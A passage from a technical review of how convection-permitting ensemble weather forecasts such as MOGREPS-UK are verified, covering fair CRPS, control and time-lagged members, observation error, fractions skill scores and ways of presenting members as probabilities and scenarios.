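Using this shortcut, Leutbecher calculates in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that going from 50 to 100 members improves the CRPS by 1%, while going from 50 to 20 worsens it by 3%. By the same rule, the increase from 12 to 18 members in MOGREPS-UK would improve the CRPS by 2.6% if all the members were exchangeable and reliable. An ordinary comparison of the two versions would include that gain even if the forecasts themselves were no better.

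Leutbecher checked the rule with 200-member ECMWF forecasts for the summer of 2016. For large-scale winds, temperatures and pressure patterns outside the tropics, the scores followed it fairly closely even though the ensemble was not perfectly reliable. Forecasts of extremes need more members. In simulations with a Gaussian distribution, the score for the 98th percentile was about 7% worse with 50 members than with infinitely many, compared with 2% for the CRPS.

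### What the control does to the CRPS

In the idealised case, the average scores in °C are:

| | 17 perturbed members | 17 perturbed members and control | 18 perturbed members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.5974 | 0.5945 | 0.5955 |
| Fair CRPS | 0.5642 | 0.5642 | 0.5642 |

Adding the control improves the ordinary CRPS by 0.5%, slightly more than adding an 18th perturbed member would, but does not change the average fair CRPS. The control differs by 0.80°C on average from both the truth and a perturbed member, so its effects on the error and spread terms cancel.

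This would happen whatever the control's value, because if the truth and the perturbed members have the same distribution, any fixed value is equally far from both on average. Even a useless control that was always 5°C too warm would leave the average fair CRPS at 0.5642°C, so an unchanged fair score is not evidence that the control is good.

*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a related weakness in the fair CRPS of a single forecast. If every member but one matches the observation exactly, the last member can have any value without changing the score. The paper therefore trains its machine-learned ensemble on the fair CRPS with a small amount of the ordinary CRPS mixed in.

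When the ensemble is underspread, the control's effects on the average error and the credit for spread no longer cancel. Suppose the perturbed members have a spread of only 0.5°C. The control is still 0.80°C from the truth on average, but only 0.40°C from a perturbed member. Including the control lowers the average error by 0.005°C and the credit for spread by 0.009°C, so the fair CRPS rises from 0.610 to 0.614°C, or 0.6%. In an ensemble with too much spread, the control would improve the score.

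Including the control also means that the score is no longer strictly fair. With 17 perturbed members and a control, the fair CRPS is best when the perturbed members have a spread of 1.05°C, which is 5% too large, to make up for the control's position in the middle. This improves the score by only 0.06%, so it would hardly matter in practice. With two perturbed members and a control, however, the spread with the best score would be 1.64°C. A centre that tested new perturbations with such a small ensemble could choose ones that were far too large.

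### Members that are not independent draws

Ferro shows that no useful score can be fair for every exchangeable ensemble, because the right adjustment depends on how the members are related. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, explains that dependence between members changes the distances between them, so the spread term no longer describes the distribution they are drawn from. The fair CRPS gives that term more weight than the ordinary CRPS does, and in small ensembles dependence can bias the fair score more.

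Independence here means independence on a given day. If members are correlated over a season only because they forecast the same weather, that correlation does not cause this problem.

Recentring lowers the fair CRPS. The 17 perturbations from one global run add up to zero, so the members' errors cannot all be in the same direction. Shifting 17 independent draws with a spread of 1°C so that their mean equals the centre of the truth's distribution keeps the distances between them the same but brings each member slightly closer to the truth on average. The fair CRPS then falls to 0.547°C, which is 3% below 0.564°C, the best average score that any forecast distribution could achieve in this case.

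The comparison of spread with error also changes, because the ensemble mean no longer contains any sampling error. The factor (n + 1)/n still corrects for that error, which makes the spread look 2.9% too large. Adding the control almost cancels this effect, bringing the ratio of spread to error to 0.997. These figures apply at the start of a forecast, with all the members centred on one analysis. Time-lagging and the growth of storms would weaken the constraint in MOGREPS-UK.

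A fair score does exist for some kinds of dependence. For yes-or-no events, if every pair of members has the same known correlation c, Ferro multiplies the usual adjustment for ensemble size by

1 + cn/(1 − c)

For 17 members with a correlation of −1/16, this is zero, so the ordinary Brier score would need no adjustment. The correlation, c, is between the members' yes-or-no forecasts, and it would not be exactly −1/16 for recentred temperatures. The evaluator has to know c from the design of the ensemble, because estimating it from the forecasts being tested would make the score unfair again.

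Adding more members may also be impossible without reusing initial conditions or boundary data. *GenCast* (2023), which describes another machine-learned global ensemble, reports the ordinary CRPS because its forecasts start from a limited set of existing analyses. More members would have to reuse those analyses, and the fair CRPS does not account for that. MOGREPS-UK has a similar limit because the global ensemble that supplies its boundary data has only 17 perturbed members.

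### Lagged members with different errors

To see what time-lagging does, we can leave out the control and suppose that nine of the 17 perturbed members are new and eight are old. The new members and the truth have a spread of 1°C about the centre of the new forecast. The old members and the truth have a spread of 1.2°C about the centre of the old forecast, so each group is reliable on its own. Later observations have typically moved the new centre 0.66°C from the old one.

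The combined ensemble looks overspread. Its average S² is 1.32°C², or 1.40°C² after multiplying by 18/17, while the squared error of its mean is 1.17°C². The ratio of spread to error is 1.10. On average, the members are further from one another than from the truth, partly because the two groups have different centres. The combined ensemble would pass the test exactly if both groups had about 10% too little spread. The spread of a lagged ensemble can therefore match its error even when the members of every age are underspread.

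The fair CRPS of the combined ensemble is 0.5874°C. A very large ensemble with the same proportions of old and new members would score 0.5892°C, so the fair formula scores the combined ensemble only 0.3% too favourably. The error is larger in small ensembles. With one new and one old member, the formula gives 0.564°C instead of the correct 0.592°C, because the only pair has members of different ages.

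*Sonny-ENS* calculates a fair CRPS for 51 members, 17 from each of three trained models. Members from the same model may be more alike than members from different models, which could bias the score. The bias should be small because pairs from the same model make up 32% of all pairs, compared with 33% in a very large ensemble from the same three models.

### An adjustment for groups of members

*Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles*, by Ben Bouallègue, Ferro and colleagues, corrects this bias by treating each group separately. If group i has a total weight of λᵢ, the CRPS is

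CRPS = Σ λᵢEᵢ − ΣΣ λᵢλⱼDᵢⱼ

Eᵢ is the average absolute error of the group's members. Dᵢⱼ is half the average absolute difference between members of groups i and j, and within a group it includes each member's zero difference from itself. To estimate the score with Mᵢ members in each group instead of mᵢ, the evaluator keeps the weights and multiplies each within-group term Dᵢᵢ by

mᵢ(Mᵢ − 1) / [Mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)]

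For a very large ensemble, this factor is 9/8 for the nine new members and 8/7 for the eight old ones. The differences between groups need no adjustment because no member belongs to both. In the lagged case, the result averages the correct 0.5892°C.

The method allows the groups to have different errors, but it assumes partial exchangeability and that the relationships between members do not change as groups grow. The factor is undefined for a group with one member, but a single control can stay in the calculation if the larger ensemble would also have only one control, because there are then no within-group differences to adjust.

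Ben Bouallègue's team tested the adjustment on temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 18 km and 29 km ensembles over the summer of 2016. They compared several combinations, using up to 50 fine-grid and 200 coarse-grid members, and then tried to predict the differences in score from a few members of each kind:

| Members used from each grid | Computing compared with the full test | Correlation with the full results | Score differences that were statistically significant |
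|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 0.99 | 83% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.98 | 78% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.94 | 57% |

In the full test, 85% of the differences were significant, so using only eight members from each grid lost very little. Cutting the number of days was a less efficient way to save computing. Ten days of full-size ensembles took about as much computing as 92 days with eight members from each grid, but ranked the combinations less accurately (a rank correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.88).

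The adjustment failed when the fine-grid and coarse-grid members had matching starting perturbations, which made the combined ensemble no longer partially exchangeable. The estimated score was clearly biased for the first six days of the forecast. The team also expects problems with fixed multi-physics ensembles.

The same formula gives the best weights for two groups. The weight of the first group is

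λ₁ = (C₂ − C₁ + R) / 2R, with R = 2D₁₂ − D₁₁ − D₂₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the groups on their own. In the lagged case, the nine new members should have 76% of the weight, compared with 53% if every member counts equally. The nine new members alone score 0.627°C, all 17 with equal weights score 0.625°C, and all 17 with the best weights score 0.612°C. The old members are thus almost worthless with equal weights, but improve the score by more than 2% with suitable ones. In a very large ensemble the best weight for the old members would be zero, because in this case they contain no information that the new forecast lacks.

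### Choices for the evaluator

The simplest choice is to exclude the control. The adjustments for ensemble size then apply to the perturbed members, if they are exchangeable and close to independent on a given day. However, the ensemble being scored is no longer the one that users receive. In the idealised case, leaving out the control makes the ordinary CRPS 0.5% worse.

An evaluator can also score the control separately. Its average absolute error should be compared with that of a single perturbed member (in the idealised case, 0.80°C for the control and 1.13°C for the perturbed member), not with the CRPS of the whole ensemble, which improves with more members. Because each forecast has only one control, the comparison needs a long record. In MOGREPS-UK, the perturbed members should also be the same age as the control, or the comparison will mix the effect of age with that of the perturbations.

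*A two-step machine learning approach to statistical post-processing of weather forecasts* (2022) treats the control of an 11-member AROME ensemble separately from the ten exchangeable perturbed members, but calculates the ensemble variance from all 11. If the control equalled the mean of the perturbed members, that variance would be 9% lower than the variance of the perturbed members alone.

Scoring by group keeps every member and shows whether older members are less accurate or have too little spread, but it leaves a smaller sample. The 18 members of MOGREPS-UK form 153 pairs, and only 16 of those pairs contain two perturbed members of the same age, so estimates of the spread within groups will be noisy. The evaluator also needs an archive that records each member's starting time and which member is the control.

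Some evaluators compare ensembles of equal size instead of using the fair CRPS. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) reduces a 200-member ensemble to ten values to compare it with a ten-member one, because its members are not exchangeable. It uses ten evenly spaced quantiles instead of ten random members. The quantiles preserve the shape of the larger ensemble's distribution but also keep much of the advantage of its size. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, ten such quantiles would score about 9% better than ten random draws from the same distribution.

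The ordinary CRPS of all 18 members can judge the probabilities users receive without assuming that the members are exchangeable, because it scores the distribution as issued. It would be a poor guide for tuning the perturbations, because it favours ensembles with too little spread and cannot distinguish better forecasts from the effect of adding members.

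## How operating ensembles compare with gauges and radar

Evaluators know the true value in the idealised cases, but for real forecasts they have only readings from thermometers, rain gauges and radars. These readings would differ from the members' values even if the forecasts were perfect, which makes an ensemble look more overconfident than it is. Evaluators therefore need to estimate this difference before they can say how much spread an ensemble lacks.

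### Why an observation is not the truth a member predicts

Rain gauges and radar both have errors. Wind carries some drops past a gauge. A radar measures the signal that raindrops reflect from a beam well above the ground, and software converts that signal into a rainfall rate. The UK network's software corrects for hills and for rain that weakens the beam, removes false echoes, and uses gauges to correct the overall bias, but some errors remain. In *Assessing spatial precipitation uncertainties in a convective-scale ensemble*, Dey, Plant and colleagues (2016) left out times when the radar gave rates above 300 mm an hour, which they judged unphysical, and times when several radars were offline. They treated the rest of the radar data as the truth.

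A gauge also samples a far smaller area than a member describes. A gauge with an opening 20 cm across collects rain from about 0.03 square metres, while a 2.2 km grid box covers 4.8 million square metres. If a shower drops 8 mm on a quarter of the box and misses the rest, the box average is 2 mm, and a member that forecasts 2 mm is exactly right. But a gauge in the box reads either 8 mm or nothing, so the forecast appears to be wrong by 6 mm or 2 mm. Meteorologists call this mismatch representativeness error. It is usually larger for hourly rain than for daily totals, because differences between showers partly cancel over a day.

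Temperature comparisons have a similar problem in hilly country. Air typically cools by about 0.65°C for every 100 metres of height, so a thermometer in a valley 200 metres below the model's smoothed ground should read about 1.3°C higher than the forecast. Evaluators can correct for the height difference, but not for a frost hollow or a sunny wall that the model does not represent.

### How observation error imitates a lack of spread

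Suppose that the true grid-box temperature and 18 exchangeable members all have a spread of 1°C about the same centre. The thermometer's total error, including representativeness, has a standard deviation of 0.75°C. That error adds 0.75², or 0.56°C², to the squared error of the ensemble mean but adds nothing to the spread:

| | Members and truth | Members and thermometer | Members with added noise and thermometer |
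|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared spread, times 19/18 (°C²) | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.65 |
| Squared error of the mean (°C²) | 1.06 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| Spread divided by error | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Verifying value outside the members' range | 10.5% | 18% | 10.5% |

The ensemble is perfect, but its spread looks 19% too small when compared with the thermometer. In the last column, the evaluator has added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75°C to each member. Each member now represents a possible thermometer reading instead of a possible grid-box average, so the members and the observation are exchangeable again. To compare spread with error, the evaluator can instead subtract 0.56 from the squared error, which is the form Dirkson and Buehner give, but a rank histogram requires adding the noise to the members.

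The effect is strongest when the spread is small. With the same thermometer, a perfect ensemble with a spread of 0.5°C would look 43% underspread, while one with 2°C would look only 6% underspread. Observation error therefore matters most in the first hours of a forecast, when the spread is small.

Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, tested these effects with the three-equation Lorenz model. They ran 60,000 forecasts for each of 12 set-ups, with 50 perturbed members and a control. When the ensemble had the correct spread and the observations were exact, the rank histogram was almost flat. Adding noise to the observations made it strongly U-shaped, very similar to the histogram of an ensemble whose starting perturbations were four times too small. Adding the same noise to the members made the histogram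 flat again. Reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against forecast probabilities, were much less sensitive to the noise.

They then applied the method to ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of wave height, using observations from buoys and platforms off North America and the British Isles from autumn 1999 to March 2002. In the three-day forecasts, more than 25% of the observations lay outside the range of the members, compared with the 3.8% expected for a reliable ensemble of that size. When they added noise to match the buoys' estimated error, 12% of the wave height, the share fell below 10%. Observation error therefore explained most of the excess, though the ensemble still appeared to have too little spread.

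The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the observation error. If the thermometer's real error were 0.5°C and the evaluator assumed 0.75°C, an ensemble with 17% too little spread would pass the test. However, the histogram can reveal this mistake. When Saetra and colleagues added noise to an underspread ensemble but kept the observations exact, the histogram had a hump in the middle as well as raised ends.

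Rain needs a different kind of noise, because bell-shaped noise would produce negative amounts and could not represent a point that will probably stay dry but has a small chance of 8 mm when the area average is 2 mm. *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts* (2020) uses a censored shifted gamma distribution to describe the rain at a single point, given the average over the area. This distribution has a long tail towards heavy rain, and its negative values count as zero. One of the datasets used to fit it came from a dense network of gauges, which shows directly how much nearby readings differ.

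Evaluators can avoid the mismatch of scales by comparing the forecast with a later analysis on a similar grid. But analyses have errors too and are not independent of the forecast. At the start of an ECMWF forecast, the members lie symmetrically around the analysis, so the analysis cannot fall outside their range. Saetra and colleagues suggest that this affected the histograms for up to a day.

### The double penalty and the fractions skill score

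Scoring each grid box separately also penalises a slightly misplaced storm twice, once where the rain fell and once where the member put it. This is known as the double penalty. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm on one grid box and a member puts it in the next box. The member is 10 mm too low in the first box and 10 mm too high in the second, so its squared errors add up to 200 mm². A forecast of no rain is wrong only in the first box, so its total is 100 mm², half that of a member that predicted the storm almost perfectly.

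The double penalty applies when two members with storms in different places are compared with each other, just as it does when a member is compared with observations, so it does not by itself make an ensemble look underspread. But point-by-point scores ignore the distance between the storms, so they can't show whether the storm positions differ between members by the right amount.

The fractions skill score, which the experiments on spread used to compare members, can also compare a forecast with radar. It compares the rainy fraction of the square around each point, so a near miss can score above 0. For example, if the forecast shower and the observed shower each fill one box in a single row and are two boxes apart, the score is 0 when rain is averaged over one box at a time, 0.33 over three boxes and 0.60 over five. A forecast with no rain scores 0 at every size, so it no longer beats the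 near miss.

An ensemble has two versions of the score. The dispersion score, dFSS, is the average over all pairs of different members:

dFSS = average of FSS(member i, member j)

The error score, eFSS, is the average over all the members compared with radar:

eFSS = average of FSS(member i, radar)

A high dFSS means the members have similar rain patterns, so it indicates low spread, while a high eFSS indicates high skill. If the radar is exchangeable with the members, pairing a member with the radar is statistically the same as pairing two members, so the two scores have the same average whatever the ensemble's size. If dFSS is higher than eFSS over many forecasts, the members resemble one another more than they resemble the radar, and the ensemble is underspread.

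The choice of threshold affects what the score measures. With a fixed threshold such as 1 mm an hour, a model that rains too much exceeds the threshold in too many grid boxes and scores worse, even if its showers are in the right places. Gainford and colleagues instead use a percentile, such as the wettest 10% of grid points in each field. Every field then has the same area of "rain", so the score mainly measures position. But using a percentile hides disagreement between members about the total amount.

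### Agreement scales and the summer of 2013

A single score for the whole domain can hide an ensemble that is too confident over England and not confident enough over Scotland. Dey, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *A new method for the characterisation and verification of local spatial predictability*, therefore calculate an agreement scale at every grid point. The scale is the smallest distance, in grid lengths from the centre of a square to its edge, over which two rain fields are similar enough. To find it, they start with the single box and compare the two rain rates, f₁ and f₂:

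D = (f₁ − f₂)² / (f₁² + f₂²)

D is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when only one field has rain. It is also set to 1 when both are dry. The fields agree at scale S if

D ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 × S/80

If they do not, the square grows by one box on each side, and the calculation uses the average rain over the larger square. The search goes no further than a scale of 80 grid lengths, about 176 km, where the limit reaches 1 and any two fields pass.

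Suppose member 1 has 4 mm an hour in the central box and member 2 has none, so D is 1. The averages over the 3 × 3 square are 2 and 0 mm an hour, and D is still 1. The averages over the 5 × 5 square are 1.0 and 0.3 mm an hour, which gives a D of 0.45. This is below the limit of 0.51 for a scale of 2, so the agreement scale is 2 and the square is 11 km wide. Rates in a single box can differ by a factor of up to 3.7 and still count as agreeing, so agreement at that scale depends mainly on whether both fields have rain there.

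A map of the scales for one pair of fields is noisy, so the method averages over many pairs. In a 12-member ensemble, it averages the scales over the 66 pairs of members, and separately over the 12 pairs that match each member with the radar. If the members agree with one another over 20 km but with the radar only over 50 km, the ensemble is overconfident about where the rain will fall. In a dry area, a large scale means that the search found no rain to compare, not that the fields disagree.

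Dey and colleagues applied the method to MOGREPS-UK forecasts from June, July and August 2013, before the Met Office introduced recentring. Over the season the ensemble was reasonably well spread, but the location of rain tended to differ too little between members. The spread matched the error poorly when rain was light and covered little of the domain, which was also when the members agreed least. They agreed most in the north-west of the UK.

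Rainfall spread and error varied with the time of day and did not grow noticeably over the 36-hour forecast. Lead time is therefore a poor guide to how much observation error matters in rainfall forecasts. For temperature, the apparent lack of spread should fade as real spread grows, but rain may have nearly as much spread on the first afternoon as on the second.

### Trials lasting weeks or months

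In the three-month comparison by Hagelin and colleagues, MOGREPS-UK outperformed the UKV, which supports using the ensemble as a source of probabilities. This does not show that the ensemble's spread was correct, because an underspread ensemble can still outperform a single forecast.

Their month-long winter and summer trials, in which extra members helped more than a finer grid or a larger domain, need similarly careful interpretation. Going from 12 reliable, exchangeable members to 24 would by itself improve the ordinary CRPS by about 4%, whereas a finer grid improves the score only if it improves the forecast distribution.

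Porson and colleagues compared the hourly time-lagged ensemble of 18 members with the earlier 12-member version. The ranked probability score, which is similar to the CRPS but uses categories, improved most in the first few hours. They attribute the improvement mainly to an increase of about 5 to 10% in the spread in both summer and winter. The extra members can explain little of that increase. Even if the spread formula divided by the number of members rather than by that number minus one, going from 12 to 18 members would increase the spread by only 1.5%.

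Mylne and colleagues report that errors fell at most lead times, so the upgrade did more than widen the ensemble, though some of the extra spread could have come from mixing old members with new ones. The new version outperformed both the UKV and the global ensemble up to five days ahead. Combining runs from a period longer than six hours brought small further gains, in most cases larger than those from neighbourhood processing. Mylne and colleagues still describe the upgraded ensemble as "significantly underspread".

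Ensembles run outside Britain have also had too little spread. In 2019 the Met Office contributed ensembles to the Hazardous Weather Testbed, an American programme in which researchers and forecasters try out experimental storm forecasts. In Webster's monthly averages, dFSS exceeded eFSS at every lead time and scale examined, meaning that the members resembled one another more than they resembled the observations. Individual forecasts varied widely, and spread matched error well in many of them. In a trial over East Africa that spring, three ensembles had too little spread in three-hour rainfall in every sub-region.

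The American ensembles had no control member, so a control near the centre of the ensemble cannot explain their lack of spread. They also combined runs from two start times, which would normally make an ensemble look more spread out.

### Improving the error instead of the spread

An underspread ensemble can also become more reliable if its errors shrink. Gainford and colleagues tested this using large-scale blending, which brings the broad weather pattern in the UK analysis closer to the global one. They compared 18-member ensembles with and without blending from 16 June to 2 July 2019, a period of thunderstorms and settled spells, and left out the hours when both the forecasts and the radar showed almost no rain.

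Both ensembles were underspread. The gap between dFSS and eFSS was largest for squares about 50 km wide and narrowed for larger ones. Over squares more than 400 km wide, blending changed the scores as follows:

| | Skill score (eFSS) | Similarity of members (dFSS) |
|---|---|---|
| Wettest 10% of points | +0.56% | +0.41% |
| Wettest 2.5% of points | +0.37% | +0.09% |

Blending made the members more accurate but also more alike, so most of the gain in skill for the wettest 10% did not narrow the gap between spread and error. That gap shrank by at most 0.2 percentage points for the wettest 10% and by up to about 0.4 for the wettest 2.5%. Blending affected the spread for 18 to 20 hours. The differences were about a tenth as large in a winter trial, and rank histograms hardly changed in the summer trial, so blending mainly improved the forecast position of summer rain.

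To test whether such small changes could be due to chance, the team repeatedly swapped members between the two ensembles and recalculated the scores. They swapped only members that had started at the same hour, because older members have a different distribution from newer ones. For the wettest 10%, the changes in both skill and spread were larger than chance would explain. For the wettest 2.5%, only the change in skill was larger than chance would explain, and only over squares wider than about 200 km.

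Averages over the trial hide differences between regions, such as those on the evening of 29 June. The members forecast a line of storms over Northern Ireland poorly, but they also disagreed about it, as the members of a well-spread ensemble should when the weather is hard to predict. Over northern England, most members agreed on storms that were too intense and slightly too early. More spread would have been useful there, but increasing it across the whole domain would also have weakened the correct forecast of a rain band over eastern Scotland.

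### Verification from 2025 and 2026

Bush and colleagues tested the RAL3 physics package in month-long UK trials covering December 2021 and mid-July to mid-August 2022. The spatial spread of forecast rain did not change, but the rain was in the right place more often, so spread matched error more closely. As with blending, the improvement came from smaller errors. For temperature and wind, the match improved mainly because the extra random parameters added spread.

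The old and new ensembles in these trials were also driven by different versions of the global model, so RAL3 may not explain all of the improvement in the rain forecasts. This difference does not affect the comparison of RAL3 with and without the new parameters. In a ten-day trial around Darwin in northern Australia, an ensemble with RAL3 had more spread and smaller errors in temperature and wind than one with the previous package.

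The Met Office's *New scientific model upgrade is a major step forward* reports that the operational upgrade to RAL3 brought better performance scores for the UK and global models, more realistic light and heavy rain, and more accurate winter temperatures. It gives no figures for the ensemble's spread or error, so the month-long trials are still more useful evidence for those.

*Quantifying driving ensemble influence on operational convection-permitting ensemble spread* (Gainford, Gray and colleagues, 2026) compared MOGREPS-UK with the global ensemble that drives it. MOGREPS-UK had the better spread early in the forecast, but the two were similarly underspread once the boundary conditions dominated. The two ensembles also had similar skill when fast-moving weather systems crossed the country. In convective weather, MOGREPS-UK had more spread but less skill. The greater spread on such days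 does not necessarily mean the ensemble is overspread, because the errors are larger too.

Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts from the Canadian weather service's 20-member global ensemble. Over the south-eastern United States, spread matched error once they had removed the average bias, but the members varied too much from day to day and the ensemble forecast unusually high temperatures too often. This ensemble has a 25 km grid and parametrizes convection, so the result is not direct evidence about storm-scale forecasts. It does show that spread can match error in an operational ensemble despite such faults, as theory allows.

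MET Norway (2025) verifies forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and rain from the Nordic ensemble, a regional Arctic model and ECMWF's global model. Comparing several models at the same stations partly removes the effect of observation error. Instrument error adds the same amount to each model's average squared error, so it cancels in the difference between models. Representativeness error does not cancel fully, because a coarse grid box differs more from a single station than a fine one does.

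### What could make an ensemble look underspread

The usual explanation for too little spread is that the ensemble leaves out some of the real uncertainty. This is plausible for MOGREPS-UK, which has no storm-scale starting perturbations of its own apart from the differences between successive analyses. Time-lagging and the new land-surface parameters both increased the spread and brought it closer to the error, which is also consistent with this explanation. However, any added noise increases the spread, whether or not it represents the missing uncertainty.

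The 2026 comparison with the global ensemble suggests examining the boundaries at longer lead times, when changes to the regional physics can do little to offset global members that agree too closely. Mylne (2025) suggests combining several models and using alternative boundary conditions. Driving the same regional model with ECMWF's ensemble, which Webster lists among the Met Office's plans, would test the role of the boundaries directly. If the gap closed, the global perturbations were probably too small. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely lie in the regional model or the observations. Because the two driving ensembles would also have different errors, the test would have to examine spread and error separately.

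Model bias can imitate a lack of spread. Dirkson and Buehner show that, with observation error removed, the squared spread (adjusted for ensemble size) minus the squared error averages

−(mean bias)² + (excess variance of a member) − 2 × (excess covariance between members)

Excess variance is measured relative to the variance of the truth, and excess covariance relative to the covariance between a member and the truth. An ensemble with the correct spread of 1°C and a constant bias of 0.5°C would look about 11% underspread, because the bias adds to its error but not to its spread. Adding perturbations would widen the ensemble without correcting the bias. Subtracting the average error at each place before the comparison removes a constant bias, but not one that changes with the weather.

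The other two terms can be more misleading. Dirkson and Buehner analyse a case in which the members' departures from the long-term average are twice as large as those observed in reality, while every correlation is correct at 0.9. If the truth has a standard deviation of 1°C, a large ensemble has a spread of 0.63°C and an error of 1.00°C, so it appears badly underspread. Halving every member's departure from the average is the correct remedy and reduces both spread and error to 0.32°C. Adding noise until the spread reached 1.00°C would flatten the rank histogram but make the forecasts worse.

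Circumstantial evidence suggests that model error matters for British rain. In the 2019 trial, the model produced the lightest and heaviest rain less often than radar showed, and the lack of spread was worse for the wettest 10% of points, which include lighter rain, than for the wettest 2.5%. RAL3, which produces more light rain, then improved the match without changing the spatial spread. However, light showers are also hard to place, and radar may misjudge them. A stronger test would compare ensembles with the old and new physics under the same driving model.

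Observation error probably explains part of the gap, especially for single stations in the first hours, but it is unlikely to explain the American result on its own. The ensemble was underspread even over squares 176 km wide, the largest in that comparison, where random errors in individual radar pixels largely average out. Errors that affect a whole region, such as those from a badly calibrated radar, would remain. Gainford and colleagues' percentile thresholds remove the effect of a radar that reads uniformly high or low, but not of one that reads correctly near its site and too low further away.

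Differences between members are the least likely cause of the apparent lack of spread. In the idealised case, including one unperturbed control with 17 perturbed members made the spread look 2.7% too small. The effect on the fractions skill scores is similar, because the control is in 11% of the pairs of members but only 6% of the pairs of a member with the radar. Mixing members that started at different times usually has the opposite effect, so it is more likely to hide a lack of spread than to create one.

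| Explanation | Where the gap should be largest | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing perturbations | Where the omitted uncertainty affects the weather | New spread appears in the same places as the errors |
| Model bias | In the same places or types of weather each time | The gap closes after correcting the members' mean and variance |
| Observation error | At single stations, and where spread is small | The gap closes after adding noise estimated from a dense network |
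| Non-exchangeable members | In ensembles with few members or a wide range of ages | The gap changes when the control is left out or each age is scored separately |

Evaluators could apply these tests to the same archive of forecasts, because one cause of a gap between spread and error can mask another. As a baseline, they could treat one perturbed member as the truth. That member has no observation error and the same model biases as the others, so any gap must come from differences between the members or from chance. Adding realistic radar errors to that member would then show how large a gap observation errors alone could produce. If the gap against the real radar were larger still, the rest would have to come from the model or from missing perturbations.

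## How members are turned into forecasts and decisions

A forecaster cannot issue 18 different forecasts of tomorrow's rain, so the members of an ensemble such as MOGREPS-UK have to be reduced to a probability, a map or a few scenarios, or passed on to another model. Each of these uses depends on its own assumptions about the members.

### Counting and averaging

Suppose that six members each produce one storm, which drops 12 mm of rain on one of six towns and leaves the others dry:

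| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Town D | Town E | Town F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Member 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average map shows light rain in all six towns, although no member forecasts light rain in any of them, and someone checking the map for flood risk would find none. The map's total is still 12 mm, the same as in every member, and if the ensemble is reliable, 2 mm is the forecast with the smallest average squared error for each town.

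A map of the highest value at each town has the opposite fault. It shows 12 mm in all six towns, a total of 72 mm, which is six times what any member produces. It may look like a reasonable worst case for one town, but it greatly exaggerates the worst case for the region.

Counting members gives each town a 17% chance of more than 10 mm, assuming that the members are equally likely and the ensemble is reliable. The probability also depends on how the forecaster defines the event. For example, the chance of a storm in at least one of the towns is 100%. A longer period raises the probability just as a larger area does. Mylne shows Met Office maps for one day of the 2012 Olympics, which give the chance of rain heavier than 16 mm an hour in a single hour and at any time in an 18-hour period. The Met Office now calculates its daily chance of rain for the second week from the fraction of the day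 that is wet, so that a single shower does not give a 100% chance for the whole day.

Counts from a small ensemble are also rough. If the true chance of a downpour is 10%, 18 independent members will all miss it 15% of the time, and 12 will all miss it 28%. These misses leave gaps in the map. If the six storms hit boxes 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 in a row of grid boxes, the count gives 17% in those boxes and zero in boxes 3 and 6, even if the weather is just as dangerous there. Averaging the probabilities over three boxes at a time gives 11% in every box from 2 to 7.

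The Met Office used this neighbourhood method for its Olympic forecasts. *The spatial behaviour and evaluation of a convection-permitting ensemble* describes averaging the probabilities over squares about 30 km wide, each covering almost 200 boxes of the 2.2 km grid, with some further smoothing. The result is still the chance of rain at a point, not the chance of rain somewhere in the square.

The method assumes that a storm was equally likely to form anywhere in the neighbourhood. This is reasonable for scattered showers over flat country. Where a ridge or a line of converging winds fixes the position of the rain, the averaging lowers the probability along the line and raises it in places that will probably stay dry. The Met Office notes that the best width for the squares should vary across the map and between forecasts.

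The ensemble mean is more useful for pressure and temperature, which vary more smoothly than rain. According to ECMWF's user guide, *Medium Range Forecasting*, the mean is generally more accurate than the control beyond the short range and changes less from one run to the next. But as the members diverge, averaging weakens the pressure differences across the map, so a forecaster who estimates wind from a mean pressure chart will tend to forecast winds that are too weak. The mean cloud may also be inconsistent with the mean rain. ECMWF recommends showing the mean with a measure of the spread or with probabilities, for example mean pressure with the chance of gales.

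### Showing every member

A "postage stamp" chart shows a small map for each member, so forecasters can see whether a 30% chance of snow comes from one large area that some members place further south or from scattered showers in every member. Mylne describes a three-day forecast of snowfall on 1 March 2018, during Britain's severe "Beast from the East" winter weather. The members agreed on heavy snow showers near the north-east coast but disagreed widely about heavy snow in south-west England. The Met Office issued a yellow warning for the south-west, which here meant a low likelihood of a high impact, and later raised it to red as the uncertainty fell.

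This use makes the fewest assumptions because it leaves the members as they are, but it also takes the most time. Eighteen members with hourly maps for five days give 2,160 maps of a single variable. A forecaster who looks through them quickly may remember the most dramatic map and overlook how many members disagree with it.

### Grouping members into scenarios

Clustering reduces the number of maps by grouping similar members and showing one from each group. The Met Office has long used a tool called Decider to classify members by broad weather pattern. The Met Office's *Application and verification of ECMWF products 2024* (2024) lists the risks of coastal floods, river floods and landslides among Decider's applications.

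Gainford and colleagues tested a more detailed method on rainfall, using an experimental Met Office tool. It marks the wettest 10% of grid points in each member for every three-hour period, and then estimates how far the marked areas in one member are from those in another:

distance = 0.808 × Q × r

Q is the fraction of the marked areas that do not overlap, and r is the radius over which the tool must smooth the two maps before they are similar enough. If two showers do not overlap (Q = 1) and r is 25 km, the distance is about 20 km. The tool averages these distances over 12 hours.

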